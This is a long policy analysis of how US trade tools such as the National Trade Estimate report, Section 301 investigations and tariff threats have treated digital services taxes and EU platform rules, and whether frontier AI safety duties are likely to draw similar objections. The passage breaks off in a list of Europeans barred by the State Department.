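# Does US Trade Policy Treat AI Safety Rules Like Platform and Digital Tax Rules?

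## What US trade law can object to, and what an AI safety duty is

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates trade agreements for the United States and investigates foreign practices that hurt American business. In recent years much of its work has concerned how other governments tax and regulate large technology companies. It has investigated taxes on digital revenue and protested against European fines on Google, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over both. The European Union, South Korea and some US states have passed a newer kind of law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess severe risks, publish safety plans or report serious incidents. The question is whether the US government treats these AI safety duties as it treats digital taxes and platform rules.

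There is a decent case that US trade policy would treat AI safety rules like platform and digital tax rules, since the companies affected are largely the same. Google pays digital taxes in Europe, faces European fines over its search engine and app store, and trains some of the leading AI models. US policy is also broadly worded. In a memorandum of February 21, 2025, reprinted in Syfert's *Estimates of barriers to market access*, Trump promised tariffs against foreign burdens that are "discriminatory, disproportionate" or designed to move money or intellectual property out of American companies. He told officials to consider any foreign regulation that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies". An AI safety law would fit that description fairly easily. But the memorandum specifically mentions digital taxes, limits on data flows, streaming levies, network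 fees and content moderation, and does not mention AI.

There are also reasons to expect the US to treat AI safety duties differently from platform rules and digital taxes. A safety duty raises no money for a foreign government unless a company violates it. California and New York have passed similar duties, which makes it awkward for US officials to call the EU's duties unfair.

### The annual list of barriers

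The milder of the two main instruments is the National Trade Estimate (NTE) report, which the Trade Act of 1974 requires USTR to send to the President and Congress by March 31 each year. In it, USTR must identify foreign practices that form significant barriers to US exports, investment or electronic commerce, estimate how much they distort trade and, where feasible, put a value on the lost business. USTR must also explain what it has done about these barriers, or why it has done nothing.

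Much of the report's material comes from other agencies, US embassies and public comments (USTR, 2026). USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) listed 14 categories of barrier and asked commenters to estimate the gain from removing each one, in bands from under $25 million to over $500 million. An AI safety duty would fit most easily under services, where the examples include "other restrictive technology requirements". A rule with a safety purpose can still draw complaints, since USTR invites objections to food and plant health measures that "unnecessarily restrict trade without furthering safety objectives".

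The NTE report partly reflects who chooses to complain, and those who do mostly have a commercial or policy interest in the result. *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR's Annual Report* (Jones, 2026) announced the 2027 edition filing of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. C4IP, a coalition for stronger patents and other intellectual property rights, submitted *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026). *Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath, 2026), filed for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, singled out Canada's streaming law, Brazil's digital markets bill, an Indonesian copyright law and South Korean bills on delivery platform prices. None of its headings names an AI safety law.

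A listing has no legal effect by itself. The statute sets no penalty or deadline for the country concerned, and only requires USTR to consult Congress afterward about how to address the barriers, including the "possible initiation of investigations". But *Next Foreign Trade Barrier Report May Inform US Trade Negotiations* (2025), a client note from the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, cites the administration's "extensive reliance" on the previous edition of the report in shaping tariff policy. An omission settles little, because USTR keeps the complaints it leaves out for possible use in later negotiations.

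### Section 301, step by step

Section 301 of the same act provides the penalties, letting USTR investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. The text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2024 Edition* (2024), and the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Initiation. Any interested person may petition USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to open a case. USTR can also open one itself after consulting its advisory committees. Either way it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
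2. Consultations. On the day it opens the case, USTR must ask the foreign government for talks, though it can put off the request for up to 90 days to strengthen its evidence. If the case involves a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR must use that agreement's dispute procedure.
3. Comments and hearing. USTR gives the public at least 30 days' notice to present views, and holds a hearing if any interested person asks for one. When it needs to move fast, it can do this after its determination.
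4. Determination. USTR decides whether the practice meets the legal test, normally within 12 months if no trade agreement is involved, and publishes the facts behind its decision.
5. Action. USTR can impose duties, charge fees on services, restrict them, or withdraw trade concessions. It can also settle for a binding agreement in which the other country drops the practice or compensates the United States.

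Recent cases have finished well within the twelve-month limit. On March 12, 2026, USTR opened 60 investigations into economies that had failed to ban imports made with forced labor. It held hearings in late April, consulted more than 45 governments, and ruled against all 60 economies on June 2 (USTR, 2026). It then took more than 1,600 written comments on its proposed response, held a second round of hearings in July, and announced tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on July 23, less than four and a half months after opening the investigations.

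The legal test has two branches. Under the first, USTR must act, subject to some exceptions, if a practice breaks a trade agreement, or if it is "unjustifiable" (meaning that it violates US legal rights) and burdens US commerce. Under the second, which matters more for digital rules, USTR may act if a practice is unreasonable or discriminatory, burdens or restricts US commerce, and in USTR's judgment calls for a response. A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaching any treaty if it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". The statute's list of examples is not exhaustive. "Discriminatory" includes treating American goods, services or investment worse than domestic or other foreign ones. "Commerce" includes services and transfers of information, so access to an AI model over the internet would presumably count.

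A foreign AI safety duty could probably meet this test if USTR wanted it to. Compliance takes money and staff time, which is at least arguably a burden. Discrimination would be harder to show, because a safety law usually applies to any developer above a certain size, wherever it is based. But USTR can still find a formally neutral law discriminatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2025) reports that USTR found seven countries' digital taxes discriminatory, and those taxes applied to companies by revenue and line of business, whatever their nationality.

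Comparison with American law would make a case awkward. The statute requires USTR to take account, "to the extent appropriate", of the opportunities that foreign firms enjoy in the United States. This is a weak constraint, and a similar rule in California would not by itself give a foreign government a defense. But US officials do hold other countries to the standard of American law when it suits them. When he announced the forced labor tariffs, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer argued that the United States had banned imports made with forced labor for nearly a century and that it was time for others to follow. The same reasoning would weaken a complaint about safety duties that American law already imposes.

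USTR can retaliate with tariffs on any of the offending country's goods, not only technology products, so a dispute over a model developer's incident reports could in principle lead to tariffs on food. Where action is mandatory, its value must match the burden on US commerce, but the statute sets no such limit for discretionary action.

### Why Section 301 matters more since February 2026

For most of 2025 Trump used a faster tool, the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). He declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the act. According to the American Society of International Law, these included a baseline of 10% on all trading partners and rates of up to 145% on some Chinese goods. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s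 Emergency Power Tariffs*).

Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Supreme Court IEEPA Decision* (2026), announcing a temporary 10% surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act and promising a series of Section 301 investigations. He expected these to cover discrimination against US technology companies, digital services taxes, forced labor, excess industrial capacity, drug pricing, seafood and rice. He did not mention AI rules, although a broad reading of discrimination against technology companies could include them.

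In May the US Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that the surcharge exceeded the President's authority, and the forced labor tariffs later replaced it, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026). Those tariffs apply to economies that supply 99.4% of US imports, according to a USTR figure cited in EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026). In November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including the EU and South Korea, had unreasonable practices that led to excess manufacturing capacity. The tariffs it proposed in response could begin in January 2027.

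Section 301 has thus become the main legal route for tariffs against a broad range of foreign policies. This makes it easier to work out what Washington objects to. The US government could justify an emergency tariff with a trade deficit and a grievance, but in a Section 301 case it has to identify a practice and set out the facts against it. If it used Section 301 to punish a country for its AI safety rules, there should be a document that names those rules.

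### Four kinds of rule

A digital services tax applies to the revenue, not the profit, that large digital companies earn in a country. France has charged 3% since 2019, so a company with €100 million of taxable French revenue owes €3 million even if it makes a loss that year.

Platform rules are competition duties for large online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), for instance, Google may not rank its own shopping and hotel services more favorably in search results than those of rivals. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for doing so and for restricting app developers who wanted to point users to cheaper offers elsewhere. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both the fine and the French tax.

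Content rules govern what platforms carry, remove, promote or fund. Examples include Canada's Online Streaming Act, which can make foreign streaming services pay toward Canadian productions, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks on platforms. American politicians often attack platform and content rules together. In July 2026, for example, US lawmakers asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation of both the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

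Frontier safety duties legally require developers of the most capable AI models to assess severe risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though a law may include only some of these requirements. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to regulators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state.

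These laws need some way to decide which models count, and most of them use a compute threshold. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, that gives

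6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Such a model would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but fall well short of California's 10²⁶. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with less of it. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A computation threshold also depends on how a company built a model, not on the company's revenue or number of users in the country.

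A safety duty mostly requires a company to provide information, and trade officials already have terms they can use to object to that. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer called two DMA measures against Google "de facto forced technology transfer" and intellectual property theft. A requirement to hand over details of a model's design or safeguards could draw the same complaint.

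### Six levels of objection

US objections range from a line in a report to a tariff on most of a country's exports, and lumping them together would make the record look either harsher or milder than it is. A scale of six levels helps:

1. Listing, as in the NTE report.
2. Diplomatic protest. Greer's July 2026 statement about the Google fine is an example.
3. A demand or clause in a trade negotiation. Some partners have promised in recent trade agreements to ban imports made with forced labor.
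4. A threat of retaliation. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital taxes, as described in Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
5. A formal investigation, such as the one USTR opened in July 2025 into Brazil's practices on digital trade and several other matters.
6. A tariff or other penalty, such as the forced labor tariffs of July 2026.

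Levels 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. The day after the Commission announced the Google fine, Trump said his administration was launching an investigation of EU trade practices, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Under the statute, however, USTR has to make that decision and publish it, so a presidential announcement on its own is a threat.

A higher number does not always mean more influence on the other country. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Greer told a House committee in April that USTR had possible Section 301 actions "in draft" for the EU, Australia, South Korea and some EU member states. He said he wanted outcomes more than tariffs, and cited France, which had held off on a proposal to raise its digital tax to 6%. If he was right that the threat caused the delay, it worked without a new investigation.

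AI laws tend to cover several subjects. The EU AI Act covers copyright policies for model developers and the use of AI in areas such as hiring, as well as safety duties for the largest models. An objection to "the AI Act" in these documents is therefore evidence of an objection to safety duties only if the document mentions them. Other complaints about a country's AI policy may concern which products its government will buy.

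A government's silence about a rule is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the government doesn't mind the rule or that nobody has enforced it yet. The DMA gives some support to the second explanation, since Greer's July protest came on the day the Commission announced its fine. But USTR opened investigations in 2020 into some digital taxes that were still under consideration, and Trump's 100% threat was aimed at countries that had only planned theirs. Washington can object early when it cares enough, so its silence about an unenforced safety law is some evidence, though weak, that it tolerates the law.

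## Digital services taxes: from investigation to tariff threat

The US government has taken its objection to digital services taxes through most of the scale, from complaint to announced tariff. It began with France, which in July 2019 passed a 3% tax on large companies' revenue there from targeted advertising, online marketplaces and similar services. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation the same month. USTR's list of case documents shows a hearing on August 19 and a finished report on December 2, so the inquiry took less than five months.

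### France, 2019 to 2021

USTR concluded that the French tax discriminated against American companies, naming Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. It also found the tax unusually burdensome and inconsistent with accepted principles of international taxation. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2019), USTR objected that France applied the tax retroactively, to revenue instead of income, and to revenue unconnected to a company's presence in France. If one Californian company sells an ad to another and someone in Lyon sees it, part of the price can count as French revenue. Finally, USTR found that France intended to penalize particular American companies.

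Much of this criticism would be fair even if only French companies paid the tax. Section 301 covers practices that are either unreasonable or discriminatory, so USTR did not need to prove discrimination, but it argued that the tax was both.

White & Case's *USTR Proposes Tariffs on French Goods and Possible Restrictions on Services* describes a USTR proposal for tariffs of up to 100% on French goods worth $2.4 billion a year, with possible fees or restrictions on French services. In July 2020 USTR instead settled on a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of goods such as cosmetics, soap and handbags. If trade had stayed the same, importers would have paid about $325 million a year, compared with a maximum of $2.4 billion under the first proposal. USTR suspended the tariff for up to 180 days because France had put off collecting its digital services tax. In January 2021 it extended the suspension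 indefinitely, so importers never paid the tariff.

By then USTR had opened cases on digital taxes that ten other trading partners had adopted or were considering. In January 2021 it ruled against six of them (Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom). In March USTR (2021), now under Biden, announced that it would keep all six cases going during international tax talks to keep its options open when the one-year deadline arrived. In June it approved 25% tariffs on roughly $2 billion of goods from the six countries, and suspended those too.

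The US and European governments reached a truce in October 2021, after more than 130 countries had agreed on a two-part tax plan negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The first part, Pillar 1, would have let countries tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits based on where their customers were. European governments were to drop their digital taxes once Pillar 1 took effect, and in return the US would end its tariff cases. But Pillar 1 never took effect. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee reports that negotiations stalled after the October agreement and that Trump pulled the US out of the global tax deal on January 20, 2025. The European taxes were still in place, and the US no longer had tariffs ready to use against them.

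### How a neutral threshold can single out American companies

The French law applies to companies of any nationality whose taxable digital services bring in at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. Five invented companies illustrate the effects such a rule can have.

| Company | Digital revenue worldwide | Digital revenue in France | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American search company | €200 billion | €2 billion | €60 million |
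| American marketplace | €50 billion | €500 million | €15 million |
| Chinese marketplace | €10 billion | €200 million | €6 million |
| French marketplace | €600 million | €500 million | none |
| French advertising company | €400 million | €300 million | none |

The two American companies earn 71% of the digital revenue in this imaginary France and pay 93% of the tax. The American and French marketplaces do the same amount of business in the country, but only the American one pays the tax.

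Whether this threshold discriminates against American companies is debatable. The French marketplace is a much smaller company, and governments often exempt small companies from taxes and rules. But the threshold would also suit a government that wanted to tax American companies and spare its own. This is presumably why USTR put so much weight on France's purpose. AI safety laws could raise the same question. Most of the companies that train the largest models are American, so a compute threshold could also cover mostly American companies.

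Taxing revenue also makes the burden uneven. A 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit from a company with a 30% profit margin and all of the profit from a retailer with a 3% margin.

The taxing governments have a reasonable answer to some of this criticism. Ordinary corporate tax depends largely on where a company has offices and staff, so an internet company can earn a lot from French users while booking little profit in France. A tax on local revenue addresses this, though rather crudely. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) objects to the same feature, saying that governments collect money from American companies "simply because they operate in foreign markets". The two sides mostly agree on what the tax does but disagree about whether a country is entitled to impose it.

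They also dispute the charge of bias. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* said that EU rules apply equally and fairly to all companies. Poland has been planning its own tax, and its deputy digital minister said in Money.pl's *Zwrot w sprawie podatku cyfrowego. Amerykanie schodzą z celownika* (2026) that the tax was not aimed at any particular country and would weigh heavily on Chinese platforms too. His point weakens any claim that Poland is singling out Americans, but not the complaint that foreigners pay while local companies stay below the threshold.

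### The memorandum of February 2025

Trump took up the dispute again a month after returning to office, in the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (February 21, 2025). He wrote that foreign officials "openly admit" to designing digital taxes to plunder American companies. He also complained that foreign digital regulations burden American companies more than local ones.

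The memorandum gave USTR a fairly long list of jobs:

- Decide whether to renew the Section 301 cases against the digital taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and take "all appropriate and feasible action" if it did.
- Decide whether to investigate any other country's digital tax. For Canada, USTR was also to consider a dispute panel under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement.
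- Work with the Treasury and Commerce departments to identify other foreign practices that undermine American companies, and recommend responses. A separate order covered EU and British measures that lead companies to moderate content or restrict political speech.
- Find ways to secure a permanent international ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions.
- Set up a process through which American businesses could report harmful foreign taxes and regulations.

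Trump left out AI rules even though he could have targeted the EU AI Act. The Act had been in force for more than six months, although its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

Some of the broader wording could still cover a frontier safety duty, such as a clause on foreign practices that could require an American company to "jeopardize its intellectual property". A developer could make that complaint through the new reporting process. But wording that might cover a safety law is very different from an instruction that lists six countries' taxes by name.

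### Canada's repeal

Canada's tax was also 3%, with the same worldwide revenue threshold of €750 million, and applied to Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million a year. Parliament had passed it in June 2024 and made it retroactive to 2022, so the first payment, due on June 30, 2025, covered several years.

On June 27 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff on Canadian goods within seven days. Late on June 29, hours before the first payments were due, the Canadian government said it would cancel collection and repeal the law, and the talks then resumed.

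The threat against Canada worked within about two days, and USTR needed neither a Section 301 case nor a panel. Six years of investigations, suspended tariffs and negotiations had failed to remove the French tax. Canada probably gave in because it sells roughly three quarters of its goods exports to the United States and had a much larger trade deal at stake. France relies far less on the US market and negotiates on trade as part of the EU.

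Canada may have got little in return. On August 1 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, citing reasons other than the digital services tax. A government deciding whether to give up a law under this kind of pressure would have to consider that.

### The threats of 2026

The Supreme Court's ruling against emergency tariffs in February 2026 removed the quickest way to carry out such a threat. Greer said the goal had not changed. "The tools may change," he told reporters in March, and he suggested that further investigations could cover digital taxes (Bloomberg Government, *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties*). In April, he told Congress that USTR would use its draft actions if negotiations failed (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*).

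On June 15, just before a G7 summit in France, Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on all French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax. French wine and spirits already faced a 15% tariff, so the duty on a $20 bottle would have gone from $3 to $20. President Macron refused. According to Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes* (2026), he said that Europe and the US had only just concluded a tariff agreement and now needed stability.

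Eleven days later Trump widened the threat. ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) reports that he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He was reacting to discussions of new digital services taxes in several European countries. He added that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals made with the Country, whether implemented, signed, or not". The EU had finalized its trade deal with the United States the same week.

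Trump promised to act "immediately", but he probably could not have. In *Trump Threatens to Impose 100% Tariff on European Countries Over Tech Taxes*, Swanson and Smialek (2026) noted that most of his remaining legal options take time, but that the earlier Section 301 investigations of France, Austria, Spain and Italy might let him act faster. USTR had no such findings against Poland, so it would probably have had to start a new case there, and even the fast forced labor investigations took more than four months.

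Neither 100% tariff appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. The Section 301 tariffs that USTR has imposed or proposed on European goods since June are based on forced labor and, in its November findings, excess manufacturing capacity, not digital services taxes. The EU investigation that Trump announced in July was about fines on technology companies.

The threats may still have had some effect. Poland's digital minister responded within days that work on the tax would go on (Trela, *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa*, 2026). A minister also said that the tax was about fairness and would pay for technological development, and that he would not back down (Money.pl, *Presja USA ws. nowego podatku w Polsce. Minister*, 2026). But by mid-August Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the decision was still under analysis (Interia Biznes, *Rząd dalej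 zastanawia się nad podatkiem cyfrowym*, 2026). That looks like hesitation, though governments also delay new taxes for domestic reasons.

The pressure appears to have failed at EU level. On November 21, European Council President António Costa proposed a tax on the biggest digital companies to help fund the EU's next long-term budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts*. After a summit on November 26, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the idea had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Tusk now also favors an EU-wide tax, although Rzeczpospolita's *„Polska będzie traktowana odrębnie, temat zamknięty”. Tusk po szczycie UE* (2026) reports that the leaders left without a budget deal.

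The draft closely resembles the French law. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) reports a 3% rate, with thresholds of €750 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million in the EU, and says negotiators aim to discuss the detailed law in 2027. If the EU adopts the levy, Trump's June threat would on its face apply to all 27 member states.

### Why the objection to digital taxes is so strong

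A digital services tax moves money directly from American companies to a foreign treasury, even when the companies obey every rule. US officials can therefore easily explain their complaint to voters and present it as a defense of the US tax base.

The harm from a digital services tax is easy to measure. USTR has to show that a practice burdens US commerce, and it can estimate a tax's burden by multiplying the rate by the taxed revenue. It can then set a tariff against that figure and make a simple demand that the other country stop collecting the tax. The cost of an AI safety requirement is much harder to measure, because a developer that spends heavily on testing its models for dangerous abilities might have done most of that testing anyway.

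Administrations of both parties have objected to digital services taxes, so a foreign government could not expect to wait them out until the next election. The first Trump administration opened the cases, and the Biden administration continued six of them and approved tariffs. In August 2024, Biden's USTR also began a formal dispute with Canada over its tax, ten months before Trump broke off talks.

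This agreement does not extend to technology regulation. In a letter to Greer, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using trade talks to help large technology companies escape foreign laws on privacy, competition and harmful content. Warren (2026) argued that many of these laws apply to companies above a certain size regardless of nationality, and that they mostly affect American companies because those tend to be the largest. Europeans defend their digital taxes with much the same argument, which USTR did not accept under Biden. But Warren was writing about regulation, and Senate Democrats would probably also oppose a tariff fight over an AI safety law.

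## Platform and content rules in the EU, Brazil and Canada

The Trump administration has attacked the EU's platform and content rules since early 2025 and has threatened tariffs over them several times. By early December 2026 it had not imposed any. There is no sign that USTR formally opened the investigation Trump announced in July after the EU fined Google. None of the main threats mentions AI safety duties, although a few are broad enough to include them.

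### What the DMA and DSA require

The EU adopted the DMA and the DSA in July 2022. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*, the EU wanted to give people a wide choice of safe services and to let businesses compete as fairly online as they do offline.

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes two size tests. The company must have had revenue of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or be worth at least €75 billion on the stock market. It must also run a service, such as a search engine or app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

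A gatekeeper must let people install rival app stores, for example, and may not use data from the sellers on its marketplace to compete against them. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated violations. The €890 million Google fine of July 2026 was well below those limits, at roughly 0.25% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

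The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers most online services that carry other people's content, and puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These large services must assess every year whether they spread illegal content or endanger interests such as elections and children's wellbeing. They must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give outside researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

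These duties look much like frontier safety duties, since both require large companies to assess and report the harm their products could do. The US government's main complaint about the DSA has been censorship. If it objected to compulsory risk assessment as such, it would probably have said so when criticizing the DSA.

But US officials have applied that complaint broadly. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified, that X's advertising archive was inadequate, and that X gave researchers too little data. None of these findings concerned taking down posts, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people and said that the days of censoring Americans online were over. A transparency duty can evidently draw a censorship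 complaint if it is part of a law that US officials already see as a censorship law. An AI act that combined incident reporting with rules about chatbots' political answers might draw the same complaint.

### Do the rules discriminate?

ITIF has made the fullest public argument for retaliation. In *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), it notes that two earlier attempts at transatlantic cooperation (a proposed trade treaty and a joint technology council) failed after years of meetings. It wants a Section 301 case against the DMA to be ready if the current talks also fail.

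In March, ITIF (2026) complained that governments write laws in neutral language but aim them at American companies. It described revenue thresholds, gatekeeper designations and selective enforcement as "precision-engineered" to hit a handful of American firms, while often sparing domestic and Chinese competitors. It said it had documented more than 100 such policies in dozens of countries. The types it listed include digital taxes, competition rules, forced data localization, payments to news publishers, content moderation rules, local content quotas, network fees and requirements to use local cloud providers. The list does not include AI safety duties, even though ITIF was trying to cover a wide range of policies.

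Some members of Congress agree. Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, testified that the European approach depends on whether a company is "large, successful, and, most importantly, American" (Fortune, 2025). He added that it gives foreign rivals data and technology they could never have built themselves. According to ITIF, 25 House members signed the July 2026 letter asking Trump for a Section 301 investigation.

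The Commission replies that its rules apply equally to all companies. By the end of 2025 it had named seven gatekeepers. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are American. The others are ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking, a travel company that runs its main site from Amsterdam but has an American parent. ByteDance's inclusion is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies are spared, at least under this law.

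ITIF and its allies still have a point about how the EU chose its targets. The DMA covers social networks and video sharing but not music streaming, so it places no duties on Spotify, which is probably large enough to qualify. There is also some evidence that this was intentional. Andreas Schwab, the German legislator who steered the DMA through the European Parliament, said in 2021 that the law should start with the five biggest companies. He did not want to add a European one just to please President Biden. USTR relied on similar remarks when it ruled against the French digital tax.

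The case against the DMA's content is weaker, because American courts have ordered some of the same things. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. A separate injunction, in a case brought by the game company Epic, required Google to let American app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission fined Google in July 2026 partly for preventing developers from doing this in Europe. The American orders came after trials, whereas the DMA imposes its duties in advance. That difference matters, but it is still hard to call the EU's data-sharing requirement theft while accepting a similar order from an American court as a fair remedy.

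So the charge of discrimination is at least arguable. To make the same charge against an AI safety law, a critic would have to show that its drafters had American companies in mind and that it gives those companies' competitors something valuable, though a safety plan is worth much less to a competitor than Google's search data.

### A joint statement, a threat and a price in steel

In July 2025 Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. A joint statement on August 21 set out the details, including a 15% ceiling on US tariffs for most European goods. The two sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

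In their joint statement, the US and the EU gave few specifics on digital trade. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which telecom companies want to charge services like Netflix for heavy traffic, and both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. Elsewhere in the statement they named particular European laws, on carbon, deforestation and supply chains, that the EU promised to make easier for American companies. They did not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, which suggests that they had not reached agreement on those laws.

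On August 25 Trump showed how he read the promise when he put all countries with digital taxes, "legislation, rules, or regulations" on notice. Unless they removed the discriminatory ones, he would impose substantial additional tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips. This was probably the broadest threat of the dispute. The AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models had taken effect three weeks earlier, and "rules" could easily cover them. But his examples were digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations, and the last two suggest he meant the DSA and the DMA.

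Eleven days later, Trump also threatened a Section 301 investigation, one day after the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). The Commission had fined Google for favoring its own advertising technology. It did so under the EU's ordinary antitrust law, not the DMA, so repealing the DMA would not have prevented the fine. Trump's objection is partly to the fines themselves, which makes it hard for foreign officials to work out what would satisfy Washington.

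By November the administration had a more concrete offer. The US was charging 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminum, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the EU could have a "cool steel and aluminum" deal if it rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Greer went with him to meet the EU's trade ministers. Washington also wanted changes to European environmental rules, according to eNCA's *US tells EU to rethink tech rules to secure lower steel duties*.

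Eunews (2025) reported that the American side complained in Brussels about the DMA "and similar regulations", saying that thresholds often covered almost only US companies and that enforcement was aggressive. The Commission had proposed simplifying its data protection law and the AI Act only the week before. The visitors could naturally have asked for more on AI then, and may have done so in private, but their public complaint was about competition rules.

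European officials refused the trade but kept talking. Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, said the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation". According to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025), Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič defended the rules as democratically adopted. In April 2026 he said he could offer nothing "that concerns our legislation" but wanted a digital dialogue (Euronews, 2026). The same month Greer said the two governments were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever" (cited by ITIF).

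Both accounts can be true, since the Commission can enforce a law more gently without changing it. It decides which cases to open, how fast to move and how much to fine. This is presumably why the Americans began asking for softer enforcement as well as new legislation. The European Parliament approved the Turnberry deal in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, but Stan (2026) notes in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the vote did not settle whether the DMA and DSA would survive American pressure.

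In October the US warned again that it would not lower tariffs on steel products and some other goods unless the EU eased its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission declined to comment on the warning, which Penfrat (2026), a digital rights advocate, quoted from a POLITICO report based on two unnamed people. But by December 1 the US had made about three quarters of the steel and aluminum tariff cuts it had promised, according to *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (Elvis Nilsson, 2026), an article on a Swedish site about EU affairs.

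The steel offer is level 3 on the scale, a demand in a trade negotiation. It may be more informative than the louder threats because it shows what the administration was willing to make concessions for. According to public accounts, that was mainly softer platform rules. The law firm Steptoe also identified the DMA and the DSA as Washington's greatest concerns in the EU.

### European companies and visa bans

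On December 16, 2025, eleven days after the X fine, USTR threatened European companies by name in a social media post. It accused the EU and some member states of harassing American service providers with lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It listed European firms that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the French AI model developer Mistral AI. It noted that US law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services". Accounting Today, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that a Section 301 investigation was in preparation.

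USTR named the AI company Mistral as a target for retaliation because it wanted successful European companies with American customers. The others on the list sell travel software, advertising, consulting and parcel delivery, and USTR made no complaint about how Europe regulates AI models. If USTR had carried out the threat, Mistral might have paid a fee in the United States because of the EU's actions against Google and X.

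USTR also said in the post that it would take a similar approach to other countries that follow "an EU-style strategy in this area". The area was the treatment of American service providers, so the statement does not necessarily apply to a government that copies the AI Act. Technology trade groups had warned that the EU was giving the world a blueprint for targeting American companies.

A week later, on December 23, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They were:

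- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner from France
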